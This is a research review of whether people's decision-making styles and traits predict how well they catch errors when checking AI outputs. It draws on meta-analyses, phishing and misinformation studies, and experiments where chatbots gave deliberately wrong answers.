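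In their meta-analyses, Phillips and colleagues found that time pressure weakened the advantage of reflective people, while Alaybek and colleagues found a stronger advantage in jobs with more time pressure. "Time pressure" probably means different things in the two analyses. A participant with ten seconds to answer has no time to reflect, whereas an employee with too many deadlines can still plan the day and decide what deserves attention. An overseer who has 20 seconds for each output is like the participant, while one who has a long queue but can choose how to divide the afternoon is like the employee.

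### Style or ability

Alaybek and colleagues tested whether a reflective style predicts performance only because able people tend to describe themselves as reflective. They found that reflective style still explained some of the differences in work performance after they accounted for intelligence and conscientiousness.

*What are decision styles* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, found weaker evidence that styles predict decision quality. Its 301 participants spent about five hours on 20 ability tests, a personality questionnaire, several style questionnaires and tests of five well-known biases. Excluding the cognitive reflection test, which behaved like an ability test, ten correlations between styles and biases were statistically significant. Only two remained significant after controlling for ability and personality. Both were below 0.20 and concerned outcome bias,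 the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. Fluid ability, or skill at solving unfamiliar problems, correlated at −0.47 with one bias and −0.50 with another.

The two results are compatible if ability matters most in short puzzles and habits matter more over months of work. *Cognitive reflection predicts real-life decision outcomes* (Juanchich, Dewberry and colleagues, 2015) provides some support for this. In that study, cognitive reflection predicted how well people's real-life decisions turned out, but it added nothing to the prediction once personality and decision styles were taken into account. Checking a single AI output seems closer to a short puzzle, so ability may matter more there, while habits may matter more for staying careful through a thousand outputs.

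### Dependent, avoidant and spontaneous styles

The meta-analyses leave out three of the five GDMS styles, and the evidence on those three comes from much smaller studies. Bavoľár and Orosová gave 213 of their Slovak students both the GDMS and a test of decision-making competence. The test's six parts include following a stated rule correctly, giving consistent estimates of risk and abandoning a failing course of action despite the money already spent on it.

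Sušanj (2021) studied 151 employees for a Croatian master's thesis, *Povezanost stilova odlučivanja i osobina ličnosti s radnom uspješnosti*. The employees completed the GDMS, rated their own performance and reported whether they had experienced various bad outcomes in the past five years. Colleagues, usually two per employee, rated the quality of each employee's decisions.

The Slovak figures below are regression coefficients for each style, controlling for gender and the other styles. The Croatian figures are plain correlations. A dash means the link was not statistically significant.

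| GDMS scale | Competence test, Slovak students | Colleagues' ratings of decisions, Croatian employees | Self-reported decision outcomes, Croatian employees | Self-rated job performance, Croatian employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | – | 0.29 | 0.23 | – |
| Intuitive | – | −0.17 | – | – |
| Dependent | – | – | – | – |
| Avoidant | −0.26 | – | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Spontaneous | −0.29 | −0.22 | −0.27 | – |

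In the Slovak data, students' tendency to avoid or rush decisions predicted their competence better than their self-rated rationality did. The avoidant style had the largest correlation, −0.45 with consistency in estimating risk, while the rational style's positive correlations with parts of the test were no higher than 0.15. One reason may be that most people call themselves rational, so the scale distinguishes poorly between them. Gender and the five styles together accounted for 24% of the differences in overall competence, far more than the 1% in the larger meta-analysis. But the data come from one sample of students, who all filled in the questionnaires during class.

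The Croatian ratings measure employees' reputation for good decisions, which may differ from the quality of their decisions. Colleagues may give someone credit for weighing up the options, whatever the result. The employees chose their own raters, the average rating was 4.4 out of 5, and two colleagues rating the same person agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.41). The raters also judged each employee's chances of promotion, and no decision style predicted those judgments.

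Friends' ratings show a similar pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Logic Trumps Gut Instinct in Peer Reviews of Decision Makers* describes a study in which Wood and Highhouse asked 274 college students to complete the GDMS and a friend of each to rate the student's decisions. Students with a rational style were confident in their decisions, and their friends tended to rate those decisions highly. Students with an intuitive style were also confident, but their friends did not consistently agree. According to Sušanj, the dependent and avoidant styles had no significant link with the friends' ratings.

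The dependent style therefore has little connection with decision quality in these studies. How dependent people would behave as overseers is still unclear, because the competence test gave students no adviser to consult and so could not test whether they would defer to a bad one.

### Spotting fraudulent emails

Sorting phishing emails from genuine ones is similar to oversight because people judge material that someone else produced, some of which only looks sound, and can err by accepting a fake or rejecting a real message. *The Roles of Knowledge, Cue Utilisation, and Decision Styles* (2022), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, had 144 Australians sort such emails. It used the Decision Styles Scale with the statements reworded to be about email. For example, one was about gathering all the necessary information before deciding whether to click on a link.

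The thesis reports both catches and false alarms, so its results can be expressed as sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), with phishing as the signal. The first row below is calculated from the participants' average scores. The other two are estimated from the correlations, for someone one standard deviation above average in each style.

| Participant | Phishing emails caught | Genuine emails rejected | d' | c |
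|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in both styles | 36% | 19% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| More rational | 46% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| More intuitive | 23% | 15% | 0.29 | 0.88 |

People with a more rational decision style tended to reject more emails, both phishing and genuine. Rational style correlated at 0.22 with the catch rate, 0.33 with the false alarm rate and −0.01 with sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of email apart. Counting only catches would have made rational people look better at spotting phishing. In an inbox where one email in ten is phishing, the more rational person in the table would catch one extra phishing email per hundred emails and reject seven or eight extra genuine ones. That could be worthwhile if missing a phishing email does great harm, but a manager could also get this result by telling everyone to be more suspicious.

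More intuitive people caught fewer phishing emails (−0.30), mainly because they accepted more emails as genuine, whether real or fake. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, was also slightly lower (−0.18). After controlling for knowledge and other factors, intuitive style was still linked to a lower catch rate but no longer to lower sensitivity. *The roles of phishing knowledge, cue utilization, and decision styles* (2024), apparently the journal version of the thesis, likewise attributes the lower detection to a greater tendency to call emails genuine.

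Cue utilisation uniquely predicted how well people told phishing emails from genuine ones, but neither decision style did. Cue utilisation is the ability to pick out telling features, such as a suspicious link, quickly and consistently, and people develop it through repeated exposure. Knowledge about phishing, like rational style, mostly made people more cautious.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from a rational style. With 144 people, a correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true value from about −0.17 to 0.15, including the 0.11 found by Phillips and colleagues. Participants also answered the style questionnaire after sorting the emails, so the task may have influenced how they described themselves. The thesis suggests that the result may also be weak because people do not follow their general habits every time. Some earlier studies instead asked people how they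 had thought about a particular email, and in one of them careful thinking was associated with better discrimination.

*Predicting Phishing Victimization* surveyed over 300 people and, two to four weeks later, sent them a fake phishing email without warning. People were more likely to fall for it if they had both a *low* avoidant style and habits that had already left them exposed online. Avoidance, which went with poor results among the Slovak students, seems to have offered some protection here, possibly because people who put off dealing with an email don't click on its link. It may not protect overseers in the same way, because an AI output they ignore may go through by default.

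Results in this field often conflict. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* notes that the personality trait openness to experience was associated with better phishing detection in one study and worse detection in another. The paper suggests that many studies used too few emails or too few people to measure individual differences reliably.

### Judging false claims

Judging misinformation is another comparable task, because people have to accept or reject someone else's claim. *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs* (Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, 2022) combined 145 samples and found that more reflective people believed fewer conspiracy theories (r = −0.189). The correlation was about as strong for questionnaires as for performance tests, so it does not seem to depend only on the ability that performance tests measure. But low belief in conspiracy theories isn't the same as good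 judgment, because a person who doubted every claim, true or false, would also score low.

One of the bias tests in *What are decision styles* is closer to checking an AI output. Participants read a plausible claim, such as that a new medicine is linked to headaches, and rated how strongly a table of data supported it. In the headache example, people with headaches outnumbered people without them by about two to one in both the medicine and placebo groups, so the table did not support the claim. Rational style had no significant link with falling for these claims. More intuitive people were slightly more likely to fall for them, but not once ability and personality were held constant. All the claims were unsupported, so this test too could not distinguish people who judge evidence well from people who habitually doubt claims.

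Few studies relate the full GDMS to how well people spot flawed material. A close medical parallel to AI oversight would be an experiment that measured doctors' decision-making styles and had them review colleagues' diagnoses, some right and some wrong.

### From producing answers to checking them

Most of the tasks in the meta-analyses require people to produce an answer. Reflective people probably do better on these tasks because they don't settle for the first answer that comes to mind. An overseer starts with the AI's answer, often accompanied by fluent reasons. Reflection helps only if the overseer applies it to that answer, and someone who is careful with their own ideas may be less careful with an AI's.

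Production tasks also cannot separate sensitivity from the criterion. They score only whether a person's own answer is correct, so a correlation of 0.11 with correct answers does not show whether reflective people would recognise errors better or just reject more outputs. In the phishing thesis, the rational style was linked only to rejecting more. People with more spontaneous or avoidant styles did worse on the competence test, but no study described here measured both how many errors such people caught and how many false alarms they raised on material that someone else had produced.

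The size of the correlations is more useful to oversight research than their direction. If decision style predicts error-catching about as strongly as it predicts correct answers in tasks without AI, an experiment would need about 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting the link.

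## Experiments that measured decision style while an AI gave wrong answers

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, report an experiment with 810 people, more than the roughly 650 that such a test would need. They gave participants most of the Melbourne questionnaire (MDMQ) and let them consult an AI that was sometimes wrong. People who scored high on buckpassing consulted the AI more often and spent less time on its explanations. No decision style significantly predicted who got the answers right, but the researchers still emphasized buckpassing when they revised the paper in January 2026.

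### The nutrition experiment

The researchers recruited volunteers between August 2023 and April 2024 through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies in return for feedback about themselves. They excluded 107 people, mostly for finishing implausibly fast or slowly. The remaining 810 came from 69 countries and ranged in age from 12 to 90, with an average of 31.

Each participant judged whether ten statements about food were fact or myth, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two. They had to imagine preparing a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, they could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's verdict. After seeing the verdict, they could answer or click again for a few sentences of explanation. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong.

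In July 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 30 statements, and it got three of them wrong. They reversed its verdict on six more and had it write arguments for the wrong verdicts. Each participant then received ten statements, six from the 21 with correct verdicts and four from the nine with incorrect ones.

Participants answered ten MDMQ questions before the task and seven after it. The researchers left out the procrastination scale because testing it fairly would have required giving participants unlimited time. Scores ran from 0 to 12 for vigilance and buckpassing and from 0 to 10 for hypervigilance. The average buckpassing score was 4.6. "Low" buckpassers scored 0 or 1, more than one standard deviation below the average, and "high" buckpassers scored 8 or more.

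### Opening the answer, reading the explanation and relying on the AI

The table compares the two groups. The group sizes and the separate opening rates for right and wrong verdicts were calculated from the numbers of judgments that Mei and colleagues list in an appendix.

| | Low buckpassers (139 people) | High buckpassers (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the AI's answer | 25% | 33% |
| Opened it when the AI was right | 24% | 32% |
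| Opened it when the AI was wrong | 27% | 34% |
| Said they relied on the AI most or all of the time | 12% | 20% |
| Judged the statement correctly | 71% | 68% |
| Judged it correctly when the AI was right | 85% | 84% |
| Judged it correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 45% |

Buckpassing was the only style that predicted opening the AI's answer. Each extra point multiplied the odds of opening it (the chance of opening divided by the chance of not opening) by about 1.06. When the researchers adjusted for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI, the figure fell to about 1.05 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The underlying estimate shrank by less than a quarter, so the evidence became weaker but the link did not disappear. Younger people and people who knew less about nutrition tended to score higher on buckpassing, and they also opened more answers. The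 unadjusted link is enough to predict who will consult an AI, but to claim that buckpassing causes the consulting, the link would have to hold after these adjustments.

Nutrition knowledge was a stronger predictor than buckpassing. People who rated their knowledge as average opened more answers than people who rated it above average, and this difference was about as large as the model's predicted difference between the lowest and highest possible buckpassing scores.

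No decision style predicted whether people asked for an explanation, but style was related to how long they took to answer after opening one. The 548 participants who opened at least one explanation took 14 seconds on average. Each extra point of buckpassing was associated with answering 0.40 seconds faster, and each extra point of vigilance with answering 0.53 seconds slower. Someone with a buckpassing score of 8 would answer about 2.8 seconds faster than someone with a score of 1. These times include thinking and hesitation as well as reading, because they run from the click on the explanation to the final answer. The buckpassing estimate is only about twice its standard error, and the researchers tested nine hypotheses, so the result needs to be replicated.

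At the end, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (all the time). Each buckpassing point raised the odds of a higher rating by 9% (odds ratio 1.09). This adds little to the evidence from clicks, because people who had opened more answers could truthfully report more reliance. Some MDMQ questions also came after the task, perhaps including the one about preferring better-informed people to decide. Someone who had just consulted an AI several times might agree more readily with that statement. Participants in Li and colleagues' study described their styles differently before and after a short task, which gives some reason to worry about this.

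### Whether style affected accuracy

These differences in behaviour did not produce a clear difference in accuracy. In a regression that controlled for age, education and nutrition knowledge, the odds ratio for a correct judgment was 1.00 per buckpassing point (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.03). At the average accuracy of 70%, this means that someone with a score of 8 could be anywhere from about three percentage points less accurate to about four points more accurate than someone with a score of 1. Vigilance and hypervigilance had no significant effect either, so any benefit from the extra seconds that vigilant people spent on explanations was too small to detect.

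Overall accuracy can hide a difference in overreliance, because someone who always follows the AI gains on the six statements where it is right and loses on the four where it is wrong. On those four statements, high buckpassers scored 45% and low buckpassers 49%. The difference was not significant, but a moderate disadvantage for high buckpassers is still possible. Treating every judgment as independent gives a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of high buckpassers to 10 points in favour of low buckpassers.

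The 45% and 49% figures are not catch rates, because participants did not open the AI's answer for more than two thirds of the flawed statements. Someone who correctly called a statement a myth without seeing the AI's verdict had not caught an AI error.

Opening the AI's answer made a much larger difference to accuracy than decision style did. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 23% of the time if they had opened its answer and 57% if they had not. When the AI was right, participants were right 90% of the time if they had opened its answer and 84% if they had not.

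The 34-point gap on flawed statements probably overstates the harm done by the AI. Participants chose when to open the AI's answer, and those who already knew that pregnant women should not eat for two had little reason to open it. The people who did were probably less sure, or believed the myth, and would have scored below 57% without help. If they would have scored 45%, for example, the wrong advice lowered their score by 22 points, and self-selection accounts for the other 12. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. If the people who opened the answer knew less and the advice had no effect, they would have scored lower on the sound statements too, but they scored higher.

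### A limit on the effect of opening more answers

These figures allow a rough upper limit on how many extra mistakes high buckpassers made because they opened more answers. They opened 8 percentage points more of them, and opening went with a 34-point drop in accuracy on flawed statements:

0.08 × 34 points ≈ 2.7 points

Opening more answers therefore explains a difference of less than 3 points on flawed statements. The figure falls to about 2.3 points when calculated from the opening rates for those statements alone, which differed by slightly under 7 points. The true effect is probably even smaller, because part of the 34 points reflects self-selection.

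The calculation assumes that the extra answers high buckpassers opened did no more harm than the average opened answer. They might have done more harm to someone who knew the subject and opened them out of habit. But even if opening a wrong answer had always cut the chance of being right from 57% to zero, the extra openings would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 × 57, or about 4.6 percentage points.

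The limit of 2.7 points covers only one way in which buckpassing might cause mistakes. High buckpassers might also accept a wrong answer more readily after opening it, or know less about nutrition. Either of these, or chance, could explain why the observed gap on flawed statements was 4 points, which is above the limit.

Opening more answers also has benefits, which depend on how often the AI is wrong. ChatGPT originally got 3 of the 30 statements wrong, or 10%, but the experiment raised this to 40%. If a high and a low buckpasser each judged 1,000 statements at the original rate, the AI would be wrong about 100 of them. Taking the gaps at face value, the high buckpasser would get about three more of those 100 wrong than the low buckpasser, but about four more of the other 900 right. At that error rate, consulting the AI more often would not reduce overall accuracy.

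Participants in this task could answer without looking at the AI's verdict, whereas an overseer has to look at the output to check it. Buckpassers opened the verdict more often, which shows that they seek more advice when it is optional, but not how they behave when they are responsible for checking the AI's work.

Mei and colleagues write in their introduction that buckpassers are less likely to question what an AI tells them and more susceptible to misinformation. But in discussing limitations, they say that they cannot draw firm conclusions about decision performance, and the accuracy results support this more cautious statement.

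### What the design could not measure

The biggest gap in the data is that participants did not give an answer before seeing the AI's. When someone opened a wrong verdict and agreed with it, the AI may have changed their mind, or they may have already believed the myth. Researchers usually measure how advice changes a judgment by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice.

The missing first answers make it hard to compare results between experiments. Mei and colleagues' participants caught 23% of the wrong answers they opened and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.54 and a criterion (c) of about 1.01, which indicates that participants readily accepted the AI's answers. Berger and colleagues' data gave a c of about −0.63, but only for people whose first judgment differed from the AI's. Many of Mei and colleagues'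 participants may have accepted an answer because they already agreed with it.

A two-stage experiment, in which people record an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, would measure the effect of advice more clearly, but it would also change how people respond to that advice. Mei and colleagues note that deciding first reduces overreliance. This matters most for buckpassers, because they could no longer leave the whole decision to the AI.

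The experiment also had only four flawed statements per person. According to the attenuation formula, an experiment of this size is only just large enough to detect a true correlation of 0.20 between style and skill. It has about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, the size found in the tasks without AI. The chance is lower still for error-catching, because the average participant opened only about 1.2 of their four wrong answers.

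The AI also gave its wrong answers on harder statements. People who did not open the AI's answer correctly judged 84% of the statements the AI got right, but only 57% of those it got wrong. The AI could not have caused this difference, because they had not seen its answer. Each statement always came with the same AI answer, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a wrong answer from the difficulty of the statement.

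At least one of the AI's supposed errors is debatable. The answer key lists "The day should always start with breakfast" as a fact, and the AI called it a myth. A well-informed participant could reasonably agree with the AI, but the scoring would count this as overreliance.

The flawed explanations may not resemble the mistakes overseers will meet either. For six of the nine wrong verdicts, the researchers chose the conclusion and had a 2023 version of ChatGPT argue for it. Current models would probably judge most of these statements correctly, and their errors are more likely to be in long or technical work. Finding one bad line in a large program is a different kind of work from rejecting a false claim about food. Decision style might matter more when checking takes an hour than when it takes 14 seconds, but this experiment cannot test that.

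The researchers acknowledge that little was at stake. The pamphlet was imaginary, and a mistake only led to a worse score on the results page. Higher stakes might not have helped people catch more errors, however. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong, although the difference in deference was not statistically significant. It would still be unwise to treat either higher stakes or longer deliberation as a sign of better checking.

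### A reanalysis that would help

Mei and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could examine error-catching more directly. Most usefully, they could keep only the statements where participants opened the AI's answer, about 2,400 judgments, and estimate how each style affects sensitivity and the criterion. Benk and Miller analysed both measures with mixed-effects models, which account for repeated judgments by the same person.

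The model could take this form:

z(chance of rejecting the AI's answer) = (a + b × style) + (k + m × style) × x

Here x is ½ when the AI is wrong and −½ when it is right, and z is the same conversion as in the formulas for d' and c. For a person with a style score of zero, k is the sensitivity and a is the criterion with its sign reversed. Each extra point of style changes a person's general readiness to reject answers by b and their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones by m. If buckpassers simply accept more answers, right or wrong, b will be negative and m near zero. If they are worse at recognising errors, m will be negative.

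The model should also adjust for the difficulty of each statement and each person's knowledge of nutrition. In an earlier survey, 503 people judged the same statements, and their answers would give a separate estimate of difficulty. These adjustments would reduce self-selection bias but not remove it, because people who know equally much about nutrition may still differ in how sure they are about a particular statement.

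Even this analysis could detect only fairly large effects. High buckpassers opened 178 wrong answers and low buckpassers opened 150. With so few answers, a direct comparison of the two groups would have an 80% chance of reaching significance only if their catch rates differed by about 13 percentage points or more. Using everyone's exact score would make the analysis more sensitive, but detecting small effects would still require new data.

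### Executives who received the same recommendation

Meissner and Keding asked 140 senior executives in the United States whether to invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities (*The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021). All the executives learned that an AI system had recommended the investment. They then stated how likely they were to invest, how much they would commit and how much input they wanted from AI.

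The researchers used four styles that closely follow the GDMS: rational, dependent, avoidant, and a combined intuitive-spontaneous style. Rational executives seemed reluctant to give up control, while avoidant ones were happy to let the AI decide. Given the same advice, executives with some styles invested up to 18% more than those with others.

Based on these results, Meissner and Keding describe three kinds of executive. "Skeptics" want to understand the details and keep control, so they do not follow the AI's recommendation. "Interactors" treat it as one of several sources of information. "Delegators" largely leave the decision to the AI, partly to avoid blame if it goes wrong. Delegators resemble the buckpassers in the nutrition experiment, who also turned to the AI more often.

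The results show that executives with different styles responded differently, but not that those with any one style were better at catching errors. The investment had no right answer, so a skeptic who turned it down may have rejected either a bad recommendation or a good one.

Researchers also cannot tell from a single recommendation whether an executive can distinguish sound recommendations from flawed ones or simply tends to reject them. To find out whether skeptics are better overseers, researchers would have to give each executive many recommendations, some sound and some flawed, and count both the flawed ones accepted and the sound ones rejected.

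The differences may not have come from how executives responded to AI. Everyone received the recommendation, so there was no comparison group, and we don't know how much executives with each style would have invested without it. Spontaneous executives, for example, might commit more money to any attractive opportunity. Meissner and Keding also do not report how many executives had each style or how uncertain the 18% figure is.

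### Null results, and other meanings of "style"

Mei and colleagues mention an earlier study by Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018) that compared "maximizers", who examine the options carefully to find the best one, with "satisficers", who stop at one that is good enough. The groups did not differ in how they interacted with a system's recommendations. Maximizing resembles vigilance, so this result is consistent with the lack of any link between vigilance and opening the AI's answer. But the 2018 participants always received recommendations, so the study could not test whether the groups differed in seeking them out. It also measured how people used recommendations, so it provides little evidence about whether they detect bad ones.

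A second near-null result concerns decision-making style in a different sense. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build certain AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or an AI that gives medical advice. They used a language model to classify whether people's reasons weighed costs and benefits or appealed to rules, such as the view that teaching children requires a human. Participants also completed what the researchers call decision-making style questionnaires, which measured utilitarian beliefs, empathy and moral values. Their scores had almost no relation to the kind of reasoning they used. Mun and colleagues suggest that the kind of reasoning may depend more on the AI system in question than on a person's character. Because participants did not complete the GDMS or MDMQ and had no AI output to check, the result is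 not evidence that deliberate and avoidant people oversee AI equally well.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) studied the style of the AI's conversation. Its 240 participants ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. For some participants, the AI adapted its way of talking to their personality. This had no reliable effect on their rankings, but that result has no bearing on whether a person's decision style matters. Adapting the AI's arguments to participants' circumstances and values raised the share who reconsidered from 35% to 59%. Like the executives' investment, the ranking had no correct answer.

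### Experiments that used the GDMS

*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) is the recent study closest to a direct test with the GDMS. It reports two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options, such as two apartments in the first experiment, and uncovered facts about them one at a time. Some participants had an AI assistant that summarised their notes. They chose when to ask for a summary and when to stop searching.

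In the first experiment, people with a more rational or more avoidant style used the assistant more (r of about 0.20 for each). Quan and Chin report these correlations as significant, but with 37 people using the assistant, a correlation of that size would normally have a p-value of about 0.23. They may have counted each person's three decisions as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the second experiment, people with a more rational style requested more summaries (r = 0.36), but only about 36 people had the assistant, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.62. The link with avoidant style did not reappear.

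Rational people were interested in summaries, but vigilant people did not open ChatGPT's answers more often in the nutrition experiment, and rational executives were reluctant to give up control to an AI. The kind of help may explain the difference. Quan and Chin's assistant organised information that participants had gathered and let them choose, whereas the AI in the other two studies recommended an answer. People who like to analyse may welcome help with the analysis but still want to reach the conclusion themselves. This is speculative, since no study has compared the two kinds of help directly.

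Quan and Chin did not plant errors in the summaries. They scored whether participants chose the better option, but not whether participants noticed when a summary left out or distorted something in their notes. A future version could add such errors with little change to the task, and participants' own notes would provide a clear standard for judging each summary.

No computer-science preprint from 2025 or 2026 seems to report an experiment that both gave people the GDMS and scored how well they detected AI errors, though a psychology or medical journal may have published one. The predictions about dependent and spontaneous overseers therefore remain largely untested. The MDMQ has no close equivalent of either style, so even a full reanalysis of the nutrition data could not test them.

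## Experiments on trust, thinking habits, ability and expertise

Researchers who study wrong AI answers have measured decision style less often than how much people trust AI, how much they enjoy thinking, how well they solve unfamiliar problems and how much they know about the subject. Some of these other measures predict quite strongly who follows a wrong answer, whereas buckpassing had no clear link with accuracy in the nutrition experiment. The comparison is indirect because none of the experiments below gave participants the GDMS or the MDMQ.

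### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven reworded puzzles from a test of cognitive reflection. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

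Most participants had a chatbot next to each puzzle and could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. The puzzles it got wrong varied randomly from person to person, so its errors were not concentrated on the harder puzzles, unlike in the nutrition experiment, where the wrong answers fell on the harder statements.

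In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles for which they never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

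Participants who opened the chatbot had a catch rate of 20.2% and a false alarm rate of 7.3%, which give a sensitivity (d') of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 1.14. The values were similar in the nutrition experiment (d' = 0.54, c = 1.01). In both experiments, people readily accepted the AI's answers and were poor at telling right ones from wrong ones.

Not everyone who followed a faulty answer was misled by it, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The overall figures imply that people who did not open the chatbot solved about 45% of the puzzles, much the same as people working alone. Those who opened it would probably have done about as well without it, but they solved at most 20% when it gave a faulty answer. The faulty answers therefore lowered their success rate by roughly 25 percentage points.

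People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

### Who followed the faulty answers

After the puzzles, participants filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The table gives odds ratios from Study 1 for someone one standard deviation above average on each measure. A value above 1 means the behaviour was more likely. In the last column, the figures for trust and fluid intelligence are for adopting the chatbot's faulty answers, while the figure for need for cognition is for adopting its answers in general.

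| Measure | Opening the chatbot | Solving the puzzle when the chatbot was faulty | Following an answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |

These are large effects. If a typical participant followed 80% of faulty answers, the model would predict about 93% for someone one standard deviation more trusting and about 48% for someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence. Differences between group averages would be smaller because the model also includes a separate baseline for each person.

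People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, opened the chatbot less often, which seems to have protected them from its faulty answers. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at resisting what it said. An overseer has to look at the output, so would not have this protection. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who enjoy thinking problems through and reason well are more likely to push back on a faulty answer, but in Study 1 that was clearly true only of people who reasoned well.

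The trust result is weak in a different way because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot. Some of the link may exist because catching the chatbot's mistakes lowered their trust. Catching mistakes is less likely to affect scores on a timed intelligence test with right answers, so this is less of a problem for the intelligence result. But fluid intelligence also helps people solve these puzzles themselves, which lets them see that the chatbot is wrong. It might help much less with an error that only a cardiologist would recognise.

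Study 1 also measured need for closure, the desire for a definite answer and dislike of open questions, which is closer to a decision style. People who scored higher on it were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11), but the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.05 to 4.25), and Shaw and Nave did not measure it again in the later studies. Spontaneous decision-makers might behave similarly, but none of these experiments tested that.

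In Study 2, all 485 participants had access to the chatbot, and about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were again more likely to follow its answers (odds ratio about 2.5), but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not predict following them. The lack of a link with these two traits does not contradict Study 1, because the analysis combined right and faulty answers. An able person who follows more of the right answers and fewer of the faulty ones may follow an average number overall. Because the answers were combined, the trust result also shows a general readiness to accept answers, not overreliance in particular.

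Study 2's evidence about need for cognition is also weaker than it first appears. People who used the chatbot at least twice scored lower on need for cognition than people who used it once or never (3.36 against 3.57), and the p-value was very small. However, the degrees of freedom suggest that this test counted each puzzle as a separate observation. In Shaw and Nave's separate regression analysis of chatbot use, the link with need for cognition was not significant (p = 0.10).

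For Study 3, the main text reports these traits only in an analysis that pools all three studies. That analysis covers cases where people opened a faulty answer and either followed it or overruled it and solved the puzzle. The odds ratio for following was 4.36 for trust, 0.46 for need for cognition and 0.37 for fluid intelligence. Need for cognition was therefore associated with better error-catching in the larger dataset. This is compatible with the Study 1 result, because that estimate was so imprecise (0.36 to 1.51). The pooled analysis also used a stricter outcome, excluding people who overruled the chatbot but gave another wrong answer.

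### Traits compared with circumstances

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would help people catch more errors. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither incentives nor feedback. The table shows the results after participants had opened the chatbot, along with the Study 2 results for time pressure. The values of d' and c are calculated from the average rates.

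| Condition | Faulty answers overruled | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the catch rate, and people also rejected fewer right answers. They had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, probably because they worked harder on the puzzles themselves. On a puzzle with no chatbot, 64.2% of the people given payment and feedback were right, compared with 42.4% of the others. The group given payment and feedback still followed more than half of the faulty answers they opened.

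Under time pressure, people rejected right answers slightly more often than faulty ones. Running out of time may explain some of this, since Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong.

In the pooled analysis, changing the conditions of the work seems to matter about as much as a fairly large difference between people. Payment and feedback had an odds ratio of 0.38 for following a faulty answer instead of correcting it, almost the same as one standard deviation of fluid intelligence (0.37). Time pressure raised those odds, with an odds ratio of 3.19. The estimates for working conditions are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.93 for payment and feedback.

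Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their data cannot separate their effects. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without paying for accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions discussed. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

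| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded by the wrong answer, with feedback | Persuaded by the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. With feedback, people learned how reliable the adviser had been and judged its next answer accordingly. This protected them from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good one that had started to err. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so feedback gave people reason to be careful. Someone overseeing an AI that is right 98% of the time would mostly learn from feedback that accepting its answers was correct, which might make them less likely to catch the 2% that are wrong.

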